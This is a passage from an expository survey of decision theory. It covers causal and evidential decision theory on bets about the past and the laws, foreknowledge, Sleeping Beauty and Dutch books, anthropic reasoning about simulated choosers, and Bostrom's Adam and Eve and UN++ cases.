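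But if L is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, so Up(L) ≤ Up(H). And if H is true and she keeps her hand down, L must be false, so Down(H) ≤ Down(not-L). Putting these together gives

Up(L) ≤ Up(H) ≤ Down(H) ≤ Down(not-L),

which contradicts the first requirement. A suppositional theory must therefore get one of the problems wrong. EDT endorses L and raises her hand in the second problem, as it takes one box in Newcomb's. Elga is a causal decision theorist himself, and says of his premises that their appeal "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

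The proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both problems. A causal decision theorist might object that the agent's credences change as she makes up her mind, since her choice is evidence about the past. This objection doesn't help anyone who still accepts small miracles, because denying L is then better no matter how confident the agent is that she will endorse L.

### Leaving out what could not happen

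Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson propose an amendment that Kment discusses. They keep Lewis's small miracles but tell the agent to ignore an outcome if she is certain that her act could lead to it only by breaking the actual laws. She then scales up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes. Suzie ignores both $10 outcomes, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1.

This doesn't solve the bet on the laws. For that bet, Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests a separate repair, either adding impossible worlds to the theory of conditionals or describing the problematic decisions differently. In an impossible world, the agent can act differently while the past and the laws both stay the same, so endorsing L is worth 0.9. Used alone, however, adding impossible worlds would make Suzie take Bet 1 again, because P would stay the same too.

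Kment argues that both repairs together still aren't enough. In his example, yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 0.4 chance of landing heads. The agent's winnings depend on the coin and on a proposition like P, namely that the past and the actual laws settle that she doesn't raise her arm. Raising it wins her $1 if this proposition is true *or* the coin landed heads. Not raising it wins her $1 if the proposition is true *and* the coin landed tails.

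If her credence in the proposition is p, then under CDT with small miracles, raising her arm has a value of 0.6p + 0.4 and not raising it has a value of 0.6p. But people who raise their arms win only if the coin landed heads, which is 40 per cent of the time, and people who don't raise them win 60 per cent of the time. The amendment doesn't help, because she could win or lose with either act, so she has no outcome to ignore.

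On Kment's own theory, the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with every fact her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If she is certain of determinism, the only compatible act is the one she actually does, so the theory agrees with EDT that she should take Bet 2. If she is certain that nothing outside her influence settles her act, every act is compatible, and the theory agrees with CDT.

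| Account | What stays fixed | Betting on the past | Betting on the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's small miracles | the past | Bet 1 | deny L |
| Dorr and Goodman | the laws | Bet 2 | endorse L |
| Small miracles, ignoring outcomes that break the laws | the past | Bet 2 | deny L |
| Impossible worlds | the past and the laws | Bet 1 | endorse L |
| Kment | the past and the laws, for compatible acts only | Bet 2 | endorse L, with exceptions |

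Kment accepts some surprising exceptions. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that L is true and the past makes her deny it, 0.1 that L is true and the past makes her endorse it, and 0.3 that L is false and her answer is unsettled. Endorsing L is compatible only with the second and third possibilities, in which L has a 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25 per cent chance of being true. Denying L is compatible only with the first and third, in which L has a 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 33 per cent chance of being false. She should therefore deny L, even though she is 70 per cent confident that L is true.

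Kment's theory also changes what a causal decision theorist should do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the million is in the box. If she is certain that the past gave her choice a chance of 0.9999 without settling it, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If she is certain that the past settled it, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. Kment argues that this jump is reasonable, because learning that the past permits an act is strong evidence about the prediction only if the past settles the choice.

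Even a small credence in determinism is enough to change her decision. If her credence is only 0.01 and she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, Kment's formula gives taking one box a value of about $502,500 and taking both a value of about $498,500. Anyone who adopts his theory to protect CDT from Ahmed's bets must therefore take one box in this problem unless she is almost certain that determinism is false.

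Joyce (2016) defended Bet 1 in a version of the case where the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. If it is true, he argued, only one act is compatible with the past and the laws, so she isn't really facing a choice. She should therefore deliberate on the assumption that determinism is false, and Bet 1 is then better whether or not P is true. According to Elga, Joyce's considered view is more nuanced and concerns which cases are genuine Newcomb problems.

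Kment objects that the past might settle what an agent does by settling that she makes a genuine decision to do it. He also describes a choice between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who deliberates only on the assumption that determinism is false will choose the second bet, even if she is almost certain that she will lose $1,000,000. This is a strong objection to ignoring determinism altogether, since the agent cares what happens to her whether or not she has a genuine choice.

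### News from the future

An agent may also have evidence about what her act will lead to. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that comes from the future events themselves, for example through a time traveller or a crystal ball. Lewis thought such cases were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb problems. Gallow argues that they create no new problem for CDT, and that some of the apparent problems come from a poor theory of supposition.

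In one example, a bet on a fair coin gains $100 if the coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails, and a reliable oracle reports that it will land tails. Versions of CDT that use the coin's chances still value the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, so they recommend taking it. Gallow blames the use of chances. If you refuse a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it seems true that you would have won if you had bet. Betting has no influence on how the coin lands, so we should hold the result fixed as well as the chances. The bet is then worth −$50 to someone who knows the coin will land tails.

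The oracle's news can also be about something the agent does influence. Suppose she must flip either a black coin with a two-thirds chance of heads or a white coin with a two-thirds chance of tails. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she wins and loses nothing. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails.

If she flips the black coin, she loses $90 and would have done better with the white one. But if she flips the white coin, the oracle's news was about that coin, and flipping the black one would have been worth ⅔ × 90 − ⅓ × 90 = $30. If her credence that she will flip the black coin is c, flipping it is worth 30 − 120c dollars. CDT therefore recommends the white coin when c is above ¼ and the black coin when c is below ¼. Gallow thinks this is a real problem for CDT, but it is the same instability as in Damascus.

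Hitchcock and Stern treat foreknowledge differently. Suppose Santa has left presents for you and your sister, one containing a toy and the other coal, and the oracle says that the present you put a sticker on contains the toy. On Hitchcock's theory, you should put the sticker on your own present. Gallow replies that the sticker doesn't affect what Santa gave you, so you have no more reason to put it on your own present than on your sister's. He also rejects Glymour and Meek's view of the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the sticker is evidence about the toy even if placing it is an intervention.

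Stern holds the foreknowledge fixed. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a would-be smoker that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well smoke. Gallow supposes that nothing else is likely to blacken her lungs, so smoking may kill her and not smoking would probably save her. If she decides not to smoke, she should start to doubt the oracle. This seems right, since knowing that something will happen doesn't mean it will happen whatever you do.

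### CDT or its conditionals?

Gallow's principle is to hold fixed every fact that doesn't causally depend on the choice. This works for the fair coin, because the coin can land tails whether or not the agent bets. It can't work for Elga's two problems, where neither the past nor the laws causally depend on the agent's act. Elga proved that if the agent's credence in L is above 0.5, no supposition function can keep her credences in both L and H the same whether she supposes that she raises her hand or that she keeps it down.

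The bet on the laws is a stronger objection to Lewis's conditionals than to CDT, because CDT gives the right answer if it uses the same credence in L for both acts. Ahmed's bet on the past challenges CDT more directly. Suzie needs no theory of miracles to conclude that she can't influence what happened 10 million years ago, and any theory that gives P the same credence for both acts recommends Bet 1. A causal decision theorist can accept this for the same reason she takes both boxes from a perfect predictor. If she finds the certain loss of $1 unacceptable, a different account of conditionals will help only if it lets the past vary with her act, and such an account also weakens her case for taking both boxes.

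Elga mentions that the agent could instead hold different things fixed in different decisions. She could hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws, and the distant past fixed when the prize depends on the past. She would then endorse L in the first problem and keep her hand down in the second, as a causal decision theorist wants. But she would need a rule for decisions that combine the two. Suppose raising her hand endorses L, keeping it down earns the small bonus, and she receives the large prize if H is true. She should raise her hand if she holds the laws fixed, but keep it down if she holds the past fixed. She can influence neither the laws nor the past, so lack of influence is no reason to hold one fixed rather than the other.

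## What should an agent do when it does not know which of several choosers it is?

In the cases so far, the agent may be unsure about the past, the laws of nature or the contents of a box, but she knows who is choosing and when. An agent who lacks this knowledge has *self-locating uncertainty*. *Putting a Value on Beauty* (Briggs 2010) adapts an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around a library at Stanford. He finds a biography of himself, written by an oracle, which gives the aisle and floor where Lingens is standing on 1 October 1977. He can believe every word and still not find his way out, because he doesn't know that he is Lingens or that today is 1 October.

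A state in Savage's sense describes only the world, so, like the biography, it doesn't specify who the agent is or when she is choosing. Centred worlds add this information, but not every case of forgotten identity needs them. If Lingens knew that exactly one person was lost in the library, and wondered only whether it was Lingens or a man called Ortcutt, two ordinary states would be enough. Ordinary states fail when a single world contains two people, or two moments, that the agent can't tell apart. She could then know the whole history of the world apart from her act and still not know what her act would change.

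### Sleeping Beauty

Elga published the standard example in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

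*Thirders* answer 1/3 and *halfers* answer 1/2.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga (thirder) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewis (halfer) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Elga argued that Beauty can't distinguish the two tails wakings, so she should give them equal credence. If she then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Monday with heads must therefore be as likely as Monday with tails, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. Lewis replied that Beauty expected to wake up whatever happened, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But on his view, she should raise it to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

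Briggs gives each side a rule that avoids this result. Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and stays at 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday. Under the Thirder Rule, she multiplies her credence in each world by the number of wakings in it that might be the present one, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Heads gets 0.5 × 1 and tails gets 0.5 × 2, so her credence in heads is 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3.

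Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, defends thirding within a standard theory of probability, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that if Beauty dreams before the researchers wake her, Lewis's own principles require her credence in heads to fall below 1/2 when she wakes.

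### A bet at every waking

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $10 if the coin landed tails and loses $15 if it landed heads. All the money goes into or comes out of one bank account. On Sunday, she can work out that taking the bet every time is worth 0.5 × $20 − 0.5 × $15 = $2.50, since tails would bring her $20 over two days.

When she wakes, she needs a credence in heads, and she also has to decide whether to take the other waking into account. If she follows CDT, she ignores it, because her present choice doesn't affect what she does on the other day. If she follows EDT, she counts it, because she has the same information and the same mind at both wakings, so taking the bet now is strong evidence that she takes it both times if the coin landed tails.

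| | Credence in heads | Gain counted for tails | Value if heads loses $15 | Value if heads loses $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made on Sunday | 1/2 | $20 | $2.50 | −$5.00 |
| CDT thirder | 1/3 | $10 | $1.67 | −$3.33 |
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | $10 | −$2.50 | −$10.00 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 | $20 | $2.50 | −$5.00 |
| EDT thirder | 1/3 | $20 | $8.33 | $3.33 |

When the loss is $15, the CDT halfer refuses a bet that she would have wanted to take on Sunday. When the loss is $30, the EDT thirder accepts a bet that she would have wanted to refuse on Sunday. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer bet as they would have wanted on Sunday in both cases.

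The plan gives tails double weight because the agent bets twice if the coin lands tails. A CDT thirder includes this doubling in her credence, and an EDT halfer includes it in the payoff. A CDT halfer leaves it out, so she refuses whenever the possible loss is more than $10, although the plan is profitable for any loss below $20. An EDT thirder includes it twice and accepts any loss below $40.

So the credence that leads to good bets depends on whether Beauty treats her other choice as changing with this one. Ramsey inferred people's credences from the odds they accepted, but that method fails here. If Beauty accepts the first bet and refuses the second, we cannot tell from her bets whether she is a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT.

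### Sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. In 2004, Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) presents it with the following gains and losses.

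| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | 15 |
| Monday's bet | 10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers each of these bets exactly fair, and she would want them all if the terms were slightly better. A halfer who follows EDT refuses the bets offered at her wakings because she expects to lose 20 on tails and gain 10 on heads, so accepting is worth −5 to her. Kai Draper and Joel Pust made this reply in 2008, using an earlier observation by Arntzenius.

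The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does. Hitchcock illustrated this with an unfair set of bets against a thirder. On Sunday she pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that returns 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only because the bookmaker stays away on Tuesday. If he sold her the second bet at every waking, she would gain 5 on tails. A bookmaker who slept and forgot when she did couldn't tell the days apart, so he couldn't carry out this scheme, though he could still carry out the one against halfers.

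Draper and Pust also found a Dutch book against Lewis's version of halfing, in which someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering her a bet. On Sunday, she might pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. On Monday, when her credence in heads is 2/3, she would pay 20 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. She loses 5 whichever way the coin lands. EDT doesn't prevent this, because there is no repeat of the Monday bet for her to count. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence stays at 1/2 and she refuses the Monday bet.

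Some halfers deny that these losses matter. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer's vulnerability to Dutch books doesn't make her irrational, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* attributes the losses to CDT, which it considers unsuitable for this problem. A halfer who follows CDT could also reply as two-boxers do, by saying that she can't control what she does on the other day. This defence seems weaker than the two-boxer's, because Beauty can keep CDT and avoid Hitchcock's loss by becoming a thirder, whereas a two-boxer can't get the million without giving up her theory.

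Briggs proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are immune to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and a range of similar problems. Let P(W) be the credence in world W judged from outside, N the number of wakings in it and X what the bet pays there. Both kinds of agent accept the bet when

Σ P(W) × N × X > 0.

The thirder gets the N from her credence, and the evidential decision theorist gets it from counting the bet made at every waking. Conitzer points out that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

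### Rooms of different colours

In Michael Titelbaum's variation, Beauty sees a coloured paper each time she wakes. A second fair coin determines whether the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, she can rule out only one of the four combinations of the two coins, the one in which she wakes once and sees blue. On the usual reading of the Halfer Rule, she then gives the remaining three a credence of 1/3 each, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Seeing blue would also lower it to 1/3, although the colour has nothing to do with the first coin. Briggs counts this instability against halfing.

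Suppose Beauty follows EDT and thinks she would make the same choice whichever colour she saw. Because her credence in heads is now 1/3, she values the bet with the $30 loss at $3.33 and accepts it, as an EDT thirder would. The philosopher John Pittard has proposed another version of halfing on which her credence in heads would stay at 1/2, so a halfer could still avoid this result.

Conitzer's own Dutch book doesn't depend on which version of halfing we use. Researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and the drug makes her forget Monday's waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. She can bet once on Sunday and once in each white or black room, but not in a grey one.

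| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | white or black, then grey | one white and one black |
| Sunday's bet | 22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1, so everyone accepts it. Suppose she later wakes in a white room. The sequence of rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each sequence contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both assign each a credence of 1/3, and assign a credence of 2/3 to the second coin having landed "opposite".

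If Beauty follows CDT, the bet in the white room is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, so she refuses it. If she follows EDT, she reasons that accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. The bet is then worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts it. She reasons the same way in a black room and ends up with a certain loss of 2. On Sunday, she would have valued the plan of accepting in both white and black rooms at 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3.

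She makes this mistake because seeing white walls rules out the sequence black then grey, the only one where accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts all the gains from accepting in black rooms and none of the losses. If she follows CDT, she avoids this mistake because she ignores the black rooms.

An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we saw someone being kind to a person on her left, we would expect her to be kind to people on her right too. We could also stipulate that a brain scan has shown that the colour of the room doesn't affect how Beauty decides. The problem doesn't require memory loss either, because two psychological twins in separate rooms would lose money in the same way if they shared a bank account.

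She could also avoid the loss by choosing her plan with Sunday's credences and keeping to it. But she would then be ignoring the colour of the walls, and EDT, as usually stated, requires her to use all her evidence.

### Armstrong's theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) works out what Beauty should do from the probabilities that everyone accepts, such as the fair coin's chance of landing tails, and from what she cares about, without using her credence on waking. He asks how much she should pay, at each waking, for a coupon that returns £1 if the coin landed tails.

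Suppose she wants as much money as possible in total, and the price is x. Always buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder following CDT would. If she instead cares about the average result per waking, always buying is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.5 − x. She should then pay no more than 50p.

This makes explicit an assumption behind the bets with $15 and $30 losses. Sunday's plan was worth $2.50 because all the money went into one account. If Beauty had cared about the average per waking, the plan would have been worth −$2.50 and she would have been right to refuse. Armstrong objects that the Dutch book arguments of Hitchcock and Briggs make unstated assumptions about how much each waking self values the others.

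He assumes that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, provided that her later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences, so Beauty's choice on waking follows the plan she made on Sunday. In some versions, no earlier Beauty exists to make a plan, because researchers create one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. For these versions, he assumes that how a problem came about is irrelevant, so the people they create should choose as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them.

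For selfish copies, Armstrong adds the principle that copies should make the same choices in two problems if both problems allow the same combinations of choices and give each copy the same utilities. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that treating the copies' choices as linked seems to assume EDT. He replies that any agent would want the others to follow the principle. A causal decision theorist can agree and still ask, as she would in the prisoner's dilemma, why she should follow it herself.

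Even with this principle, selfish agents may differ. Suppose the researchers create Beauty, a duplicate called Snow White, or both. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she gives no weight to a world where only Snow White exists. Buying the coupon for £x is then worth 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), so the most she will pay is £2/3. If she cares about whichever psychologically identical person exists when there is only one, the most she will pay is £1/2.

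Armstrong extends the theory to agents who aren't identical. These agents look for a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on their joint choices that comes true if they all believe it, and then choose assuming it holds. He doesn't claim this is the ideal theory for such agents, since they may disagree about how to share the gains.

He also applies the theory to Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who reasons like a thirder. In the thought experiment, physicists don't know whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and the philosopher is almost certain of the larger number simply because he exists. Suppose the larger universe would contain a trillion trillion philosophers like him and the smaller one only him. If he wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, he should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because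 so many others would win the same bet. If he cares only about his own winnings, in the psychological sense, he should bet at even odds.

This explains the bets but not what he should believe. Someone who wakes in the experiment and wants to know whether the coin landed heads gets no answer from Armstrong, who thinks probability is the wrong tool for the question.

### The chooser who may be a simulation

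Lewis suggested that a predictor could work by watching a replica of the agent. In that case, the usual argument for taking both boxes assumes that the agent knows she is not the replica. If the replica is a simulation that sees the same two boxes and thinks the same thoughts, she may have no way to tell which one she is.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss an agent whose credence that she is the simulation is 0.5. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. On CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by

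0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

One-boxing is better as long as her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1,001, so a credence of 0.5 is far more than she needs.

CDT recommends one-boxing only if the simulated chooser also cares about the real one's money. Suppose a chooser wants only what she herself will receive, and a simulation receives nothing. One-boxing then brings her no benefit if she is simulated and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues build in concern for the real agent by giving all the choosers a single utility for the final outcome.

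This argument uses only causal reasoning, since the agent one-boxes because her act might put the money there. It doesn't work if she knows that the predictor ran no simulation and only measured her brain or read her genes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might still identify with the prediction if all that matters is whether something behaves exactly as she does. That claim is much more contentious than the claim that she can't tell a detailed simulation from reality.

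Halfers and thirders disagree again if the predictor is less reliable. Suppose he tosses a coin. On heads he fills the opaque box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and fills it only if the simulation takes one box. He is right 75 per cent of the time. There is one chooser on heads and there are two on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. The agent's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3 if she is a thirder and 1/4 if she is a halfer.

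With the usual payoffs, a CDT thirder and a CDT halfer both take one box. But suppose the clear box holds $400,000. In advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. For the thirder, one-boxing is better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $66,667. For the halfer, one-boxing is worse by ¾ × $400,000 − ¼ × $1,000,000, or $50,000, so she takes both boxes even though one-boxing was the better plan in advance.

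### Can the right credences always produce the best plan?

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who devised the absent-minded driver problem, proved in 1997 that if everything that depends on the agent's way of choosing is an exact copy of her, the plan that is best in advance is always ratifiable for a CDT thirder. Cooper and colleagues tried to extend this result to predictors and twins who only resemble her.

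In their main example, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who chooses twice because a drug makes her forget the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea can randomise. If she cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora cooperates each time with probability

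F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, each time, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her, three for each of Theodora's choices, in addition to the real Dorothea. As a thirder, she has a credence of 1/7 that she is the real one.

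Her plan is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)² in advance.

| Probability of cooperating | Value in advance | Ratifiable for a CDT thirder? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

The best plan, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is ratifiable, but so is the worst plan, always defecting. If Dorothea is sure that she always defects, one cooperative choice in a simulation can't change the majority, so she has no reason to make it. In general, a plan is ratifiable exactly when a small shift towards any act brings no first-order gain in advance value. Always defecting meets this condition because it is at the bottom of the value curve, where a tiny shift makes almost no difference. CDT with these credences therefore permits the best plan but doesn't always lead the agent to it.

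Some dependences cannot be modeled exactly with simulations. If F contains a square root, for example, no fixed number of simulations will reproduce it. For any continuous F, Cooper and colleagues show that as simulation models become more accurate, their best plans approach those of the original problem. For a differentiable F, they also give a rule that needs no simulations. Under this rule, the agent's credence that she is at a particular decision point is proportional to how often that point is expected to occur, multiplied by a weight that reflects how the chooser there responds to changes in her plan. With these credences, the plan that is best in advance is again ratifiable.

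The method fails for some problems in which F jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that in one problem, the only best plan is not ratifiable under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of herself if one might exist, and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do the same. She must also give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. They also show that their results require the choosers to randomise independently once their plans are set.

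Cooper and colleagues' "best plan in advance" is also evidential, since it counts everything the plan is evidence for. If a predictor relies on the agent's genes, a causal decision theorist will still plan to take both boxes, however soon after her birth she makes the plan. She may therefore not accept the standard by which they judge her credences.

The credences are chosen to support good plans, and some of these credences are hard to accept as beliefs. Suppose one twin in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma wears red shoes and the other wears blue. For cooperation to be ratifiable under CDT, a twin who sees that their own shoes are red must still give some credence to being the twin in blue.

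## What if the choice bears on whether the agent, or anyone else, exists?

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines how many times Beauty wakes, so she has no control over it. But some choices affect how many people ever live, and some agents exist only because someone predicted what they would choose. An agent's existence can then be evidence about the state of the world, so she can't always settle her credences before considering her act.

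### Adam and the deer

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve are the first two people. They know that if they have a child, they will be expelled from Eden and have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they form a firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam then waits for the deer instead of hunting.

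His confidence comes from the *self-sampling assumption*, which is that an observer should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers who ever exist. Suppose, with smaller numbers than Bostrom's, that a wounded deer passes on one morning in 1,000, and that having a child would lead to a million people in total. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only people there will ever be, so a person drawn at random is certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't come, the chance is only 2 in 1,000,000. The odds in favour of the deer are therefore

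0.001 × 1 to 0.999 × 0.000002,

or about 500 to 1.

The rival *self-indication assumption* adds that an observer's existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Adam first multiplies each possibility's probability by its population, which gives 0.001 × 2 and 0.999 × 1,000,000. He then multiplies by the chance of being one of the first two, as before. The population cancels out, and the odds are 1 to 999 again.

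| | Deer comes | No deer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| People who ever live | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of being one of the first two | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Adam's credence under self-sampling | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Adam's credence under self-indication | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, self-sampling leads to Lewis's version of halfing, and self-indication leads to thirding. Adam's confidence in the deer is like the extra confidence in heads that Lewis allowed Beauty on learning that it was Monday, but it comes from the possibility of many extra people rather than one extra waking.

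Bostrom supports self-sampling with a simple case. A hundred prisoners know that 90 of their cells are blue on the outside and 10 are red. If each bets that his own cell is blue, 90 per cent of them win. But the same assumption supports the *doomsday argument*. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that 200 billion humans will ever live and a 95 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. When she takes into account that she is roughly the 60 billionth human, her credence in the smaller total rises to 98 per cent.

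### Is the plan a way to get a deer?

Suppose a deer is worth 10 to Adam and expulsion from Eden is worth −1,000. If he drops the plan, he and Eve will stay childless. On EDT with self-sampling, the plan is worth 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 1,000, or about 8. Dropping it is worth 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so he should adopt the plan. On EDT with self-indication, the plan is worth about −999, so he should drop it.

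CDT recommends dropping the plan under either assumption, because the plan has no influence on where the deer goes. If d is Adam's credence that a deer is coming, then

- adopting the plan is worth 10d − 1,000 × (1 − d)
- dropping the plan is worth 10d.

Dropping the plan is better by 1,000 × (1 − d), where d is Adam's probability that a deer is on its way. This holds whatever d is, but under self-sampling, d depends on what Adam expects to do. If he is sure that he will adopt the plan, d is 0.998, so he thinks that a deer is almost certainly coming and would come even if he changed his mind. The plan then only adds a small risk of expulsion, with an expected loss of about 2. CDT therefore sensibly recommends dropping the plan, but it leaves Adam with the strange belief that a deer is almost certainly on its way.

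Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist using self-sampling generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist using self-indication. The two agree about Beauty's bets, which are the same at every waking, but disagree about Adam's plan. Adam's descendants know that they aren't Adam and have no such plan to consider. The descendants affect Adam's credence only because self-sampling includes them among the people he might have been.

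The correlation between the plan and the deer also differs from the one in Newcomb's problem, where an earlier condition of the agent explains both her choice and the prediction. Nothing in Adam's past affects both his plan and the deer. They become correlated because together they determine how many people will live, and Adam already knows that he is one of the first. The householder with the crystal ball was in a similar position because she already knew that her door would be down. Treating Adam's choice as an intervention would not remove the correlation, but Lewis's formula still yields the right choice because it uses the same d for both acts.

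Bostrom likewise says that the plan indicates a deer without causing one, as a falling barometer indicates rain. He also argues that if Adam had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have come. Following Lewis, he considers the nearest world where Adam forms the intention. In that world the deer start out where they did in ours, and the laws of nature don't connect them to Adam's family planning.

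Adam can follow this argument and still expect a deer. According to Bostrom, we can be confident that the plan would have failed partly because we know, as Adam doesn't, that many people came after him. If Adam knew that we would exist, he would conclude that the plan would fail if he adopted it. Bostrom therefore considers Adam rational but mistaken, like a prisoner in a red cell who bets on blue.

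Self-sampling also affects how likely Adam should think he is to adopt the plan. Suppose an outside observer thinks Adam is equally likely to adopt it or drop it. Adopting it would probably lead to a million people, and Adam would then be unlikely to find himself among the first two. His own credence that he will adopt it should therefore be about 0.1 per cent, which is strange because he can decide to adopt it whenever he likes.

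### A plan for a world government

In a more practical version, Bostrom imagines a world government in the year 2100, UN++, that expects a series of dangerous gamma-ray bursts. It resolves to build, after each burst, enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. Suppose only one burst is possible, its probability is 0.9, and the colonies would multiply the total by 1,000. Under self-sampling, the odds against the burst become 0.1 to 0.9 × 0.001, or about 111 to 1.

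EDT with self-sampling recommends the resolution if the burst would be bad enough. CDT recommends against it unless the government thinks that a long run of such coincidences would amount to causation. In that case, the government has reason to believe the policy works if it expects to adopt it, but not if it expects to reject it. Bostrom concludes that the government should do whatever it initially guesses it will do. Both acts are ratifiable here, whereas neither was in Damascus.

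Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, still finds Adam's expectation of a deer "deeply counterintuitive". Adopting self-indication would remove that expectation, but it would also commit him to the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning. He prefers to restrict the *reference class*, the set of observers from which an agent treats herself as drawn. If Adam's class contains only himself and Eve, his descendants don't affect his credence in the deer, which stays at 1 in 1,000. In the 2001 paper, Bostrom said it was an open question whether a restricted class could support the legitimate uses of self-sampling, such as testing theories of a very large universe.

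Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) argue in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption* that one can consistently reject both self-indication and the doomsday argument. The dispute is about what Adam should believe. An evidential decision theorist can blame self-sampling for the bad advice to adopt the plan, but a causal decision theorist can reject that advice without resolving the dispute.

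### Both boxes in full view

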